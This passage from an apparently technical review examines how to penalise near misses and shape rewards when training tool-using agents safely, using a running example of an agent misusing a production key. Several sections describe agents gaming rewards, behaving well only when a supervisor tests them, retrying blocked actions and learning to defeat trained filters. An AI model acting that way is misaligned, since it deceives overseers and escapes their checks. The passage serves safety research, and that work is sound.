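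Some developers already train language model agents on the safety of their intermediate steps. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a judge model sees the whole run and can mark down an unsafe tool call even when the final answer looks acceptable. The judgement is worth up to three points, and correct formatting up to two. *RUBAS* (2026) scored each run separately for safe tool use, safe arguments, safe responses and helpfulness, and found that training on these scores improved safety on several benchmarks while the agents stayed useful. The scores in both papers cover unsafe steps of every kind, so they provide little evidence about near misses in particular. The control experiments are more informative about those.

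### Predicting a catastrophe a few steps ahead

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) begins with a failure of deep Q-networks. These networks learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. They learn mostly from recent experience. As the agent improves, it stops having catastrophes, so they drop out of its recent experience, and the network stops predicting low reward for the actions that lead to them. The agent then starts taking those actions again. A larger penalty for catastrophes does not help, because the network loses the effect of the penalty in the same way.

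Their toy example, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player earns more reward for standing higher but falls off if it goes too far. A good policy can simply move left above some height and right below it. The network finds such a policy quickly, but with further training it collapses into always moving right.

The proposed remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second network, F, that predicts whether a catastrophe will follow within k steps. Whenever a run ends in a catastrophe, the last k states before it go into a "danger" store, and the earlier states go into a "safe" store. F trains on equal numbers from each, so it keeps seeing danger states long after the agent has stopped visiting them. Its output then lowers the value that the Q-network learns for an action:

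target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Without the last term, this is the usual learning target. The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. Because half of F's training examples are dangerous by construction, its output will usually overstate the true probability of a catastrophe, so it is more useful for ranking states than for estimating that probability.

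The fear radius, k, sets what counts as a near miss. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5 for Adventure Seeker, where the player can turn back at short notice. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a short radius worked on some runs and failed on others. On the failed runs, F signalled danger only in the five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover. On the better runs, F often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, so the agent could tell mildly dangerous states from hopeless ones. They settled on a radius of 20 for Cart-Pole.

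The penalty changes the task, so it could make the agent worse at the original one. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on this loss when the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, F is accurate, and the best policy for the original task is in a danger state with probability at most ε. Under these conditions, the best policy for the penalised task loses at most λε of average reward per step on the original task. This is because the original best policy is still available, and the penalty lowers its average reward by at most λε. The new best policy must score at least as well after its own penalties, and removing those penalties can only raise its score.

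The same inequalities imply that the new policy spends no more time in danger than the old one, but they don't give the size of any reduction. The limit on lost reward is useful only when good behaviour rarely comes near harm. With ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step if λ is 0.5, but it could reach 0.4 if λ is 40, the value used for Adventure Seeker. At that λ, once ε reaches 2.5%, the limit equals the largest possible reward and rules nothing out. An agent whose job is to replace old production keys handles them in every run, so a penalty for touching a key could ruin its work.

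In the experiments, intrinsic fear ended the falls in Adventure Seeker and did far better than the plain network on Cart-Pole. In a comparison that bears directly on near misses, Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying the catastrophic states more often without marking the states that led up to them, but this did not improve on the plain network. They conclude that the danger zone seems necessary.

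The results on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were less uniform. In Asteroids, the agent with the fear penalty scored more points and lost fewer lives. In Freeway, it learned quickly, while the plain network never earned any reward in the time allowed. In Seaquest, it scored more points but lost lives at about the same rate, so a penalty for approaching harm can improve the score without reducing the harm. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that traded lives for points.

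Part of the reason for a wide radius does not apply to tool calls. A falling pole has momentum, so it must be corrected well before it crashes, but an agent that has read the production key can still decline to log in. A radius of one or two calls might therefore be enough to prevent the login. A more basic difficulty is that F learns only from runs that ended in a catastrophe, so with one violation in 500 runs, the danger store would fill slowly.

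### Charging for interventions

A guard can supply near misses before any catastrophe happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes SAILR, a method that penalises the agent whenever a guard intervenes. It needs a fairly safe backup policy, such as braking until the robot stops. For each action the agent proposes, the guard estimates two chances of eventual harm, one if the agent takes the action before the backup takes over and one if the backup takes over immediately. The guard intervenes when the first exceeds the second by more than a threshold η.

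For a coding agent, the backup could be to stop and ask the user. If logging in has a 30% chance of causing harm and asking has a 1% chance, the difference is 29 percentage points, so a guard with a 10-point threshold would block the login. Because the guard compares the two risks, it doesn't block the agent's choice when the backup would be no safer.

After an intervention, the backup takes control of the real machine, but in the training data the run ends at the proposed action with a penalty, usually of 1. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise total reward without a separate safety constraint. Ending the run there also means an agent gains nothing by retrying a blocked action with slightly different arguments, which Kang and colleagues suspected ToolGuard's agents of doing.

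SAILR's guarantee covers the trained agent after the guard has been removed. Slightly simplified, it reads:

reward lost ≤ 2P ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

chance of harm ≤ backup's estimated chance of harm + (σ + η) ÷ (1 − γ) + ε

P is the probability that the best policy would have triggered the guard. The discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. ε is the gap between the trained agent's score and the best possible score in the penalised task, and σ allows for error in the guard's risk estimates. So the agent ends up about as safe as the backup if it trains well and the guard is accurate and strict. It loses reward to the extent that the guard would have stopped good behaviour.

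In the experiments γ was 0.99, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies any error by 100. One version of the guard for a simulated point robot used a threshold of 0.08, which adds 8 to the limit on a probability. A guard for a running robot, the half-cheetah, used 0.2, which adds 20. A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee rules nothing out at those settings, and the case for them depends on the experimental results. On both tasks, SAILR caused far fewer violations during training than the constrained methods it was compared with. On the half-cheetah task, its trained robots also performed about as well as those trained with one of these methods.

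Wagener and colleagues also derive how the penalty's size affects both limits. For a penalty R, the term ε in the safety limit becomes ε ÷ R, and the factor on P in the reward limit becomes R + 1 ÷ (1 − γ). If ε stayed the same, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 with γ at 0.99 would cut the safety term to a tenth and raise the factor on P only from 101 to 110. But ε will probably grow with the penalty, because it is measured on a score that includes the penalty. On the half-cheetah, larger penalties made the trained agent safer, and did so earlier in training, but lowered its reward. Very large penalties can make the learning signal too noisy to use.

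No fixed penalty is enough if the agent can reach a state where the guard would block every action. Suppose a step earns one point and leads to such a state, while the alternative earns nothing. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a penalty of 1, the step is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the best policy takes it and then triggers the guard. A penalty of 2 would prevent that, but if the blocked state comes many steps later, discounting shrinks the penalty until the early reward outweighs it again. Wagener and colleagues think this is why one of their half-cheetah guards, which looked only one step ahead, allowed no violations during training but produced a robot that was consistently unsafe without it. A guard that planned 16 steps ahead produced a safe robot.

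A coding agent should seldom be trapped in this way, since it can nearly always stop and ask, as long as the developer does not also penalise aborts. Choosing the size of the penalty is a harder problem under GRPO. Suppose that four of eight runs repair the deployment and earn 1, and that the guard blocked a login attempt in one of those four. With a penalty of 0.5, the blocked run still scores above the group's average and gets an advantage of about +0.13, so training makes the attempt slightly more likely. The penalty has to exceed 4/7 of the task reward to make the advantage negative, or the whole task reward if the blocked run was the only one to succeed. A fixed penalty is therefore weakest on the hardest tasks, where the agent may be most tempted to use the key.

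### Charging by the size of the correction

Some filters change an unsafe action by the smallest amount that makes it safe, so the size of the change can measure how bad the proposed action was. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) subtracts α‖u − u′‖² from the reward at every step, where u is the proposed action, u′ is the corrected action and α is a weight. This worked better than the other correction penalties in the paper's tests.

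Their main experiment simulated a small drone that had to follow a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The best possible return was 250. They trained some controllers with no filter or penalty, and others with the filter on, a penalty on corrections, and starting positions from which the filter could keep the drone safe. They then tested each with the filter and without it:

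| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a light penalty (α = 1), the controller came to depend on the filter and could hardly fly the course alone. With a penalty ten times heavier, it flew almost as well with the filter and, on average, just as well without it, although the results without it varied widely between runs. A developer who tested only with the filter would choose the light penalty because it scored best, and would not notice the dependence. Language model agents trained behind a guard could likewise score well while the guard is present despite having learned poor habits.

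Every controller broke some limits when the filter was off, though heavier penalties reduced the number of violations. During training, the filter cut violations from 82.8% of steps to about 0.2%. With the filter on during evaluation, there were none.

In flights with a real drone, controllers trained with the filter and α = 1 did only slightly better than those trained with a plain penalty for actual violations, averaging 316.1 out of 375 compared with 311.7. Controllers trained with neither filter nor penalty averaged 263.5. The filter helped mainly during training, where violations fell from 14.3% of steps with the plain penalty to 6.3%. Penalising near misses may add little when violations are this common, because the violations already provide plenty of signal.

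Tool calls usually have no natural measure of distance between a blocked call and a permitted one. LeanGuard comes closest to providing one, since one of its modes searches for a nearby call that keeps the user's intent and provably satisfies the policy. A developer could count how many arguments differ between the two calls. But the count would be a poor measure of danger, because changing one argument from the test system to the live system has a very large effect.

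### When learning through a filter stalls

A filter can also hide the difference between a bad proposal and a slightly better one. If it maps a range of proposed actions to the same executed action, they all lead to the same result, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this problem, called action aliasing, can stop learning completely. In 4 of 10 Cart-Pole runs, the agent never learned the task and ended with a return between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 in the other runs. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single one, and the agent's learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

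A penalty on corrections fixed this. Proposals that led to the same executed action now received different penalties, because some required larger corrections than others, so the agent could learn to move towards actions that needed no correction. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) explains the benefit of such penalties in the same way. With a weight of 0.3, all four stalled runs recovered fully and had no violations. A weight of 1 was less reliable, and one run recovered only partly. Besides discouraging near misses, the penalty was necessary for the agent to learn the task dependably.

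GRPO learns only from differences within a group of runs. If a guard blocks a login attempt in all eight runs and none succeeds, a fixed penalty for each blocked run changes nothing, because every run receives it. A penalty that grows with the number of attempts would distinguish runs that made more attempts from those that made fewer, but an agent could then reduce its penalty by trying once instead of five times, without learning to leave the key alone.

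A penalty that depends on a filter also covers only the rules the filter checks. On two tasks with a simulated drone, the agents that Kushwaha and Biron trained this way never broke a limit the filter checked, but they broke other limits on 6.3% and 12.6% of steps, about as often as agents trained with no safety measures (7.0% and 12.2%). When the researchers added a separate penalty for violating any limit, both figures fell to zero, with a small loss of reward. A developer who penalises near misses would therefore still need to penalise violations as well.

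### Charging for every step towards a hazard

A developer can also do without a guard and charge for approaching the hazard. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering marked hazards. Two standard algorithms for constrained training, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, failed to eliminate violations even with a budget of zero, as long as the cost appeared only when the robot actually broke a rule. He and colleagues replaced that cost with a dense one:

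c = max(previous distance − current distance, 0)

The robot receives a penalty for every step that brings it closer to the nearest hazard and none for moving away. With this penalty, CPO soon reached zero violations, but its task reward dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations and kept a satisfactory reward.

Setting negative values to zero is essential. When He and colleagues allowed negative values, so that moving away from a hazard lowered the total cost, neither algorithm eliminated violations. Without discounting, the costs of a run add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot can drive straight through a hazard and still end with a negative total if it finishes far enough away. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged relies on the same cancellation, which here removed the penalty. The one-sided cost has the opposite bias to the bicycle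 reward that led to riding in circles. Going back and forth near a hazard adds to the total each time, so the robot cannot gain from it, but the cost also penalises harmless movements that the task requires.

For a coding agent, the one-sided penalty on permission distance would lower the agent's reward when it reads the production key and would not restore that reward when it moves on.

He and colleagues then searched automatically for a better cost function. They generated 50 small neural networks as candidates, trained both algorithms with each one, kept those that led to the fewest real violations, varied them and repeated. The winning function assigned a cost only to positions right next to a hazard. Added to the ordinary cost for violations, it brought PPO-Lagrangian to zero violations in every environment they tested, and CPO in all but one, where CPO could not learn the task. It preserved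 more reward than a hand-tuned safety margin that also reached zero violations, though both algorithms still earned less than with the ordinary cost alone.

When the winning function replaced the ordinary cost instead of adding to it, violations fell sharply but did not reach zero. This agrees with the drone results, which also showed that a near-miss penalty works best alongside a penalty for the harm itself. The search also strongly counters the worry that near-miss penalties are arbitrary, because it scored each candidate by the real violations that followed. But it took 100 training runs per generation, which would be very expensive with large language models, and it needed enough violations in each run to tell the candidates apart.

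### Agents that ignore interventions and agents that avoid them

All these methods assume that an agent penalised for an intervention will learn not to need one. Langlois and Everitt (2021) give the main reason to doubt this in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They study modified-action decision processes, which extend the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the executed action can differ from the one the agent chose. Depending on the algorithm, agents in this setting either ignore interventions or learn to avoid them, and an agent can avoid interventions without behaving better.

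In their example, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. In either place it can complete the task properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the agent's real action with an abort, which carries a 3-point penalty. In one run out of ten, the agent lands in the place it didn't choose. The designer wants the agent to complete the task in both places, which earns an average of 1.8 points per run.

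Q-learning assigns each reward to the action that was executed. When the supervisor replaces an exploit with an abort, the loss of 3 points counts against aborting. The estimated value of exploiting in reality stays at 3, which the agent learned when the supervisor let the exploit through during training. Q-learning also values a choice by the best action that could follow it, even if the supervisor would block that action. The agent therefore never stops entering reality and trying to exploit the flaw. It is caught every time and averages −2.6 points per run.

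An evolution strategy varies the whole policy and keeps whatever raises the total reward, so the loss of 3 points counts against any policy that gets caught. The policy it finds completes the task properly in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. It passes the supervisor's test and averages 2.7 points, more than the honest policy. Each algorithm's behaviour was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt say the Q-learning agent is arguably the better one to have, despite its low score, because its attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

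The abort in this example works as a penalty on interventions. It had no effect on one agent and taught the other to look safe during the test. This work predates GRPO, but GRPO is closer to the evolution strategy because it credits whole runs, including the calls the agent proposed. Penalties should therefore change how agents trained with GRPO behave, and some of that change may be in how the behaviour looks to the guard.

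The reply is that developers can choose the algorithm and what it records. Langlois and Everitt also tested small worlds where an agent could disable its own off switch or drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. The Q-learning agent left the switch alone but drank the whisky, and the agent trained with the evolution strategy did the reverse. Neither behaved well in both worlds, because each algorithm either accounted for changes to the agent's actions in both or ignored them in both. But if the designer records the action the agent chose instead of the one executed, the change becomes part of the environment, and a Q-learning agent learns to avoid the whisky. Recording executed actions for the off switch and chosen actions for the whisky would give the desired behaviour in both cases.

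Developers usually want the agent to learn from a blocked tool call, so the training data should contain the proposed call with the penalty attached. Kushwaha and Biron's results support this, since one run in ten stalled when their algorithm learned from executed actions instead, even with the correction penalty. PolicyGuard removes blocked calls from the trajectory, so it would need changing before anyone trained on its records. Otherwise the penalty for a blocked login would fall on the remaining calls, such as the one that read the build log.

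This reply works only when the intervention depends on the action the agent proposes at that moment. The supervisor in the example judged the agent by its behaviour elsewhere, and no way of recording single actions removes the incentive to behave differently there. Direct penalties are also easier to defend when the guard applies written rules, as LeanGuard does, than when it relies on a model's judgement, as ToolSafe does. An agent that never triggers a fixed rule has at least obeyed that rule, whereas a trained guard can make mistakes that an agent may learn to exploit. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to defeat a trained filter.

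## The case for shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Another position is that near misses should help an agent learn about harm sooner, without making their avoidance a goal in itself. On this view, reading a file that contains the production key matters only because it can lead to a login. A direct penalty for near misses can change which policy scores best, so it can steer the agent away from useful work that passes close to a hazard. Potential-based shaping also gives early feedback, but under certain conditions it cannot change which policy is best.

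### How the extra terms cancel

The method of Ng, Harada and Russell starts from a potential Φ(s), a score that the designer gives to every state s. For a language model agent, the state is everything in the run so far, so the potential can depend on any earlier tool call or result. When an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is again the discount factor, which may equal 1. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the extra rewards add up to

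[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens at every later step, and the whole sum collapses like a telescope to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so even a badly chosen potential shifts the expected total of every policy by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

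A developer who wants shaping to leave the best policy unchanged has few methods to choose from. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) credits Ng and colleagues with showing that no added reward other than potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in every possible environment. It extends the result to cases where the designer already knows certain things about how the environment responds to actions. Later researchers generalised the potential so that it can also depend on the action or the time step.

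### The same derivation for costs

For costs, the designer gives dangerous states a high potential and adds the same term to the cost c of each step:

c′ = c + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is zero at the end, the expected total cost of a policy π becomes

J_C′(π) = J_C(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

where E[Φ(s₀)] is the average potential at the start of a run. A policy therefore satisfies J_C(π) ≤ d exactly when it satisfies J_C′(π) ≤ d − E[Φ(s₀)]. The same policies remain allowed, their task rewards have not changed, and so the best allowed policy is also the same. The derivation assumes that the limit applies to costs discounted with the same γ.

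Developers can easily forget to lower the limit. Suppose the budget is one violation per thousand runs (d = 0.001), and the agent starts 10% of tasks already holding a production key, at a potential of 0.5. The average starting potential is 0.05, so the new limit is −0.049. A developer who left the limit at 0.001 would allow a true cost of up to 0.051, or 51 violations per thousand runs. Code that treats negative costs as errors, or sets them to zero, would also break the cancellation.

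### The deployment run, step by step

Suppose the developer charges a cost of 1 at the end of any run in which the agent entered the live system without permission. The potential is 0 while the agent has no access, 0.5 once it has the production key, 0.8 while it has a session open on the live system, and 0 when the run ends. With γ = 1, four possible runs have these costs:

| Run | Reading the key | Using the key | End of run | Total |
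| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never touches the key | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the key, then asks the user | +0.5 | none | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reads the key, tries it, finds it expired | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reads the key and logs in | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 + 1 = +0.2 | 1 |

The totals are the same as without shaping, but the agent now receives most of the penalty earlier, at the steps where it went wrong, and only 0.2 at the end. The benefit is easiest to see in Q-learning, where the algorithm keeps an estimate of what will follow each action. Adding the shaping term is equivalent to initializing those estimates to the potential. Before any violation has occurred, the algorithm already estimates a future penalty of 0.5 when the agent holds the key, and it then corrects that estimate from experience.

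Approaching the hazard and then retreating from it leaves the agent's total reward unchanged. If the agent loads the key into its working environment and later clears it, it loses 0.5 and then gets 0.5 back, however often it repeats this. The potential should fall only if the agent has really lost access, so it should stay at 0.5 while the key is still in the model's context. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the same requirement, that the extra rewards around any cycle of states must sum to zero.

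A developer might prefer to reward the retreat without penalising the approach, since giving up a key looks like good behaviour. Each round of loading and clearing the key would then reduce the agent's total penalty by 0.5, and two rounds would cancel the penalty for a violation. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle reward had the same flaw.

The cancellation also removes the main reason to game the signal. An agent penalised for logged near misses gains by finding the key in an old log that the counter doesn't cover. If the signal were a potential instead, the agent would avoid the 0.5 penalty for reading the key, but it would also miss the offsetting reward at the end, and an unauthorised login would still carry a total penalty of 1.

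### Endings, cut-offs and bonuses

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) repeats a condition from Grześ (2017) that the potential of every terminal state must be zero when runs have finite length. If the developer omits this reset in the deployment example, the agent that reads the key and then asks the user ends with a penalty of 0.5 for finishing with the key in hand. The reset has to cover every kind of ending, including runs that the agent abandons or a guard stops.

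Runs that hit a step limit need the same care. If the program cuts off a run while the agent holds the key, without recording a final step, the 0.5 deducted from the agent's reward is never added back. The developer can treat the cut-off as an ending with potential zero, or use an algorithm that estimates what would have followed. Müller and Kudenko's robot tasks end only at a limit of 500 or 280 steps, so their guarantee depends on one of these remedies.

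In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) ask a language model to score an agent's progress towards its current subgoal and use the score as the potential. Their proof is correct, but it assumes discounted runs that never end, in which γ^T shrinks the leftover term to zero. Their numerical check doesn't meet that assumption, because it uses an environment with three states, the last of which ends the run. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 everywhere, they report that the best policy's value moves from 0.9 to 0.71. With a zero potential at the end, it would have moved to −0.1. The difference of 0.81 is the leftover term, γ² × 1.

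All four potentials tested left the best policy unchanged, but others would change it. For example, if the final state has a potential of −10 and the other states have 0, finishing the task is worth −7.2 and never leaving the start is worth −1, so the best policy never finishes.

Hounwanou and colleagues' formula has a second gap because it scores both the old and the new state against the subgoal that was active before the step. If the agent completes a subgoal with a score of 1 and its score for the next subgoal is 0, the sum omits that drop, so the agent keeps a bonus for each completed subgoal. Scoring the new state against the new subgoal would include the drop and cancel the bonus. A near-miss potential would have the same fault if it switched halfway through a run from measuring access to keys to measuring access to customer data. Their pilot experiment does not test any of this because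 they turned the shaping off to avoid about two model calls per step.

Bonuses for individual steps or actions are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* that a bonus at every step can make longer runs score higher, and that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which run scores best. If a developer credits the coding agent with 0.01 for each step it spends without access to the live system, 100 unnecessary steps add 1 point, enough to offset one violation.

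*HARNESSMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) proves with a one-step example that a bonus for checking can change the best policy. In the example, submitting an answer immediately leads to a result worth 1, and checking leads to a result worth 0. A bonus of more than 1 for checking makes checking the best policy. Real checks are seldom harmful in this way, but many are unnecessary, and an agent rewarded for each one has a reason to run them anyway.

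Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that shaping without a guarantee can either hurt or help. They had a language model write reward functions for agents in small grid worlds. In a task where the agent has to get past lava, the average success rate fell from 64.4% without shaping to 38.2% with the model's first reward function, although results varied widely between runs. In a harder task with a key and a door, success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6% after the model revised its reward function using training diagnostics. A developer who can inspect the results and fix the reward may do well without the theorem.

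### A claimed guarantee that fails the test

A published proof can also break the end-of-run condition directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, train models to reason in a more orderly way. A checker gives r_v = 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and a trained reward model gives the reasoning a quality score q between 0 and 1. The combined reward is

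r = r_v × (1 − α + αq)

with α = 0.2, so a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns between 0.8 and 1. They state that this reward preserves the set of best policies, and they support the claim by writing the quality bonus as potential-based shaping.

The argument fails at the last step. Their potential is zero for the bare question and, for a correct answer, equals the quality score at the end. The bonus therefore sums to the discounted final quality score rather than a constant. Setting the final potential to zero, as the theorem requires, would make the total bonus zero. Their potential also depends on whether the final answer will be correct, which the earlier states don't determine.

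For example, two correct answers with quality scores of 0.9 and 0.3 are equally good under the checker alone. The combined reward gives the first 0.98 and the second 0.86, so only the first is still a best answer. This is a mild failure for pure text, because the highest-scoring answer is still correct. It can be worse for an agent whose tools have uncertain results. A method that always succeeds, with a quality score of 0.1, earns 0.82. One that succeeds 90% of the time, with a quality score of 0.9, averages about 0.88, so training would push the agent toward the less reliable method.

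The results still hold. The combined reward beat training on correctness alone by up to 3.9 percentage points, probably because it changed which correct answers the model tended to give, a change that invariant shaping cannot make.

### Why the shaping vanishes in GRPO

Even with every condition satisfied, potential-based shaping does nothing in the most common way of training language model agents. All eight runs in a GRPO group start from the same state, so shaping shifts each run's score by the same −Φ(s₀). The group mean shifts by that amount too, and the standard deviation does not change:

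[(R − Φ(s₀)) − (mean − Φ(s₀))] ÷ standard deviation = (R − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Every advantage is unchanged, for both rewards and costs. If none of the eight runs contains a violation, the group still carries no information about safety, whatever the agent did with the key.

Scoring each step separately does not automatically make shaping effective. If the algorithm scores a step by the total reward from that step to the end, the shaping terms in that total add up to −Φ(s), where s is the state in which the agent took the step. This sum is the same for every action taken in s, so it cancels again when the algorithm compares those actions. Shaping affects such a comparison only if the algorithm scores a step by the change in potential just after it, without counting the later shaping terms that offset that change.

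Judging steps by their change in potential loses the guarantee that the best policy stays the same, unless the potential is accurate. If Φ(s) equals the true expected future cost, the change in potential is exactly how much the step raised the risk. But if the designer guessed 0.5 for holding the key and the true chance of a violation from there is 2%, reading the key receives 25 times as much blame as it should.

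The older methods can combine early feedback with the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged, but they require training a second model to estimate how well a run should go. Early in training, that model predicts poorly, so the penalty of 0.5 has its full effect. Later, it learns to predict the reward that cancels the penalty, and this prediction offsets the penalty, leaving only the true effect of the step.

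Yi and Song's experiments use no shaping. Their system leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small controller to choose the model's next step: look something up, call a tool, write a draft, check it, revise it or submit it. They include the shaping theorem but set the potential to zero throughout, so the controller learned only from the final score. Another potential would not have changed the result, because they compare whole runs of the same task. It would have added the same constant to every run's score, and that constant would have cancelled as it does in GRPO.

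The controller learned to check its work more often anyway. Across six kinds of task, the number of runs with a check before submission rose from 1 to 113 out of 1,080. On an adapted version of τ-bench's retail tasks, the average score rose from 33.7% to 51.9%, while forcing a check in every run raised it by only 0.1 points. This result supports letting outcomes determine when a check is worthwhile. It's weaker evidence that the checks caused the gain, since the trained controller ran one in only 17.2% of the retail runs. On research tasks, the controller also began to submit too early in 25% of runs. The controller could learn the value of checking from outcomes only because success and failure were both common in these tasks, which is not true of serious violations.

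Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, take the other route and judge steps by the change in potential. They train agents on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The method has four steps:

1. Run the agent eight times on the same task.
2. Collect every visit to the same observation across the eight runs, and use the average later reward as that observation's potential.
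3. Score each action by how much it raised or lowered the potential, compared with other actions from the same observation.
4. Add this score to an existing step-level advantage, with less weight on tasks where the agent usually succeeds.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. Several runs reached the closed cabinet but failed later. An earlier method, GiGPO, gave every action from that point in the failed runs the same score, −0.46. With the potential added, opening the cabinet scored +0.33, while walking off to a countertop scored below −1. A developer would want the same kind of distinction between an agent that reads a key and asks the user and one that reads the key and tries it.

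With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method succeeded on 93.0% of familiar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.2% for GiGPO and 72.8% for GRPO. On WebShop, it succeeded on 75.0% of tasks, compared with 66.5% for GiGPO. With a larger model, its WebShop lead over GiGPO shrank to 1.5 points, and GiGPO did slightly better on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. The signal also needs careful weighting, because applying it at full strength on every task lowered success on familiar ALFWorld tasks to 87.6%, from 89.7% with the step-level advantage alone.

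Zheng and colleagues explicitly give up the invariance guarantee. Another limitation matters more for safety. If all eight runs fail, every potential is zero and the method has nothing to compare, as they acknowledge. The same problem arises when violations are rare, because nearly every group contains none, and a potential estimated from violations within such a group would be zero everywhere. The designer would have to get the potential from another source, such as guesses of 0.5 and 0.8 or data from a great many earlier runs.

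### Potentials from a model's judgement

A model's judgements are an easy source of potentials, and the theorem makes even poor judgements fairly safe to use. Müller and Kudenko tested this with simulated robot arms that had to open a window, press a button or turn on a light. A small vision language model judged which of two images was closer to the goal, over many pairs. Müller and Kudenko trained a second model on these judgements, scaled its output to lie between 0 and 0.9, and used it as the potential. The robot's real reward came only from reaching the goal.

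In the four tabletop tasks, only 48% to 59% of the judgements were correct, while always choosing the same image would have scored 49.5%. The robot still learned faster than with the goal reward alone, though only slightly faster on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. When the researchers added the judgements directly to the reward instead of using them as a potential, the robot learned worse behaviour on three of the five tasks in the main comparison.

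They also replaced the vision model with a program that deliberately gave wrong answers. Even when every judgement was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the robot learned more slowly at first but still learned the task. On average it ended ahead of robots with no shaping, perhaps because the misleading signal made them explore more. This is the best experimental support for the position, since the errors slowed early learning but did not replace the goal.

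Slow learning is a more serious problem when an agent is learning to avoid harm. An agent that learns slowly not to use production keys keeps using them in the meantime, whereas a robot that learns slowly to open a door wastes computation. The theorem also describes only the best policy, and training usually stops before reaching it, so an agent could finish training with habits from a bad potential that it had not yet unlearned.

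### Lucky escapes still cost nothing

The guarantee preserves the outcome cost's incentives, including any mistaken ones. An agent that tries an expired production key still has a total cost of zero. If keys are valid in one run out of five, however, an attempt has an average cost of 0.2, so the outcome cost does discourage attempts, and shaping can help the agent learn that sooner.

But developers have good reason to train agents where real harm is impossible, using dummy keys with no live system behind them. An attempt there never causes a violation, so its expected cost is zero and no potential function can make the best policy avoid it, even though some keys will work once the agent is deployed. Shaping also cannot help with violations that the cost never records, such as those involving the confidential headcount sheet in Wu and Gong's study if the checker has no record that the sheet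 is confidential.

The obvious remedy is to penalize the near miss directly, by penalizing the attempt whether or not the key works. A designer who thinks near misses are bad in themselves would say this was the right approach from the start. That designer wants the best policy to change, so a proof that shaping leaves it unchanged is a reason not to use shaping.

A defender of shaping can accept the objection and still separate penalizing wrong acts from signaling danger. Trying a production key without permission is wrong whatever happens next, so it belongs in the cost, and the developer has to choose the size of the penalty openly. Reading a configuration file that happens to contain a key is only a sign of danger, so it belongs in the potential, where misjudging its importance does less damage. This division seems sensible for events that a written rule can settle. It is harder to apply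 to a skipped check, which one developer may see as negligence and another as a harmless shortcut.

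## The case for learning a risk score from outcomes

Penalties and potentials both require the developer to decide in advance which events are dangerous and how dangerous they are. A third approach learns both from data. The developer collects many finished runs, labels each as safe or unsafe, and trains a model to estimate, from the first part of a run, how likely the run is to end badly. This estimate is the risk score. A near miss is a run in which the score rose sharply but no harm followed, whatever caused the rise.

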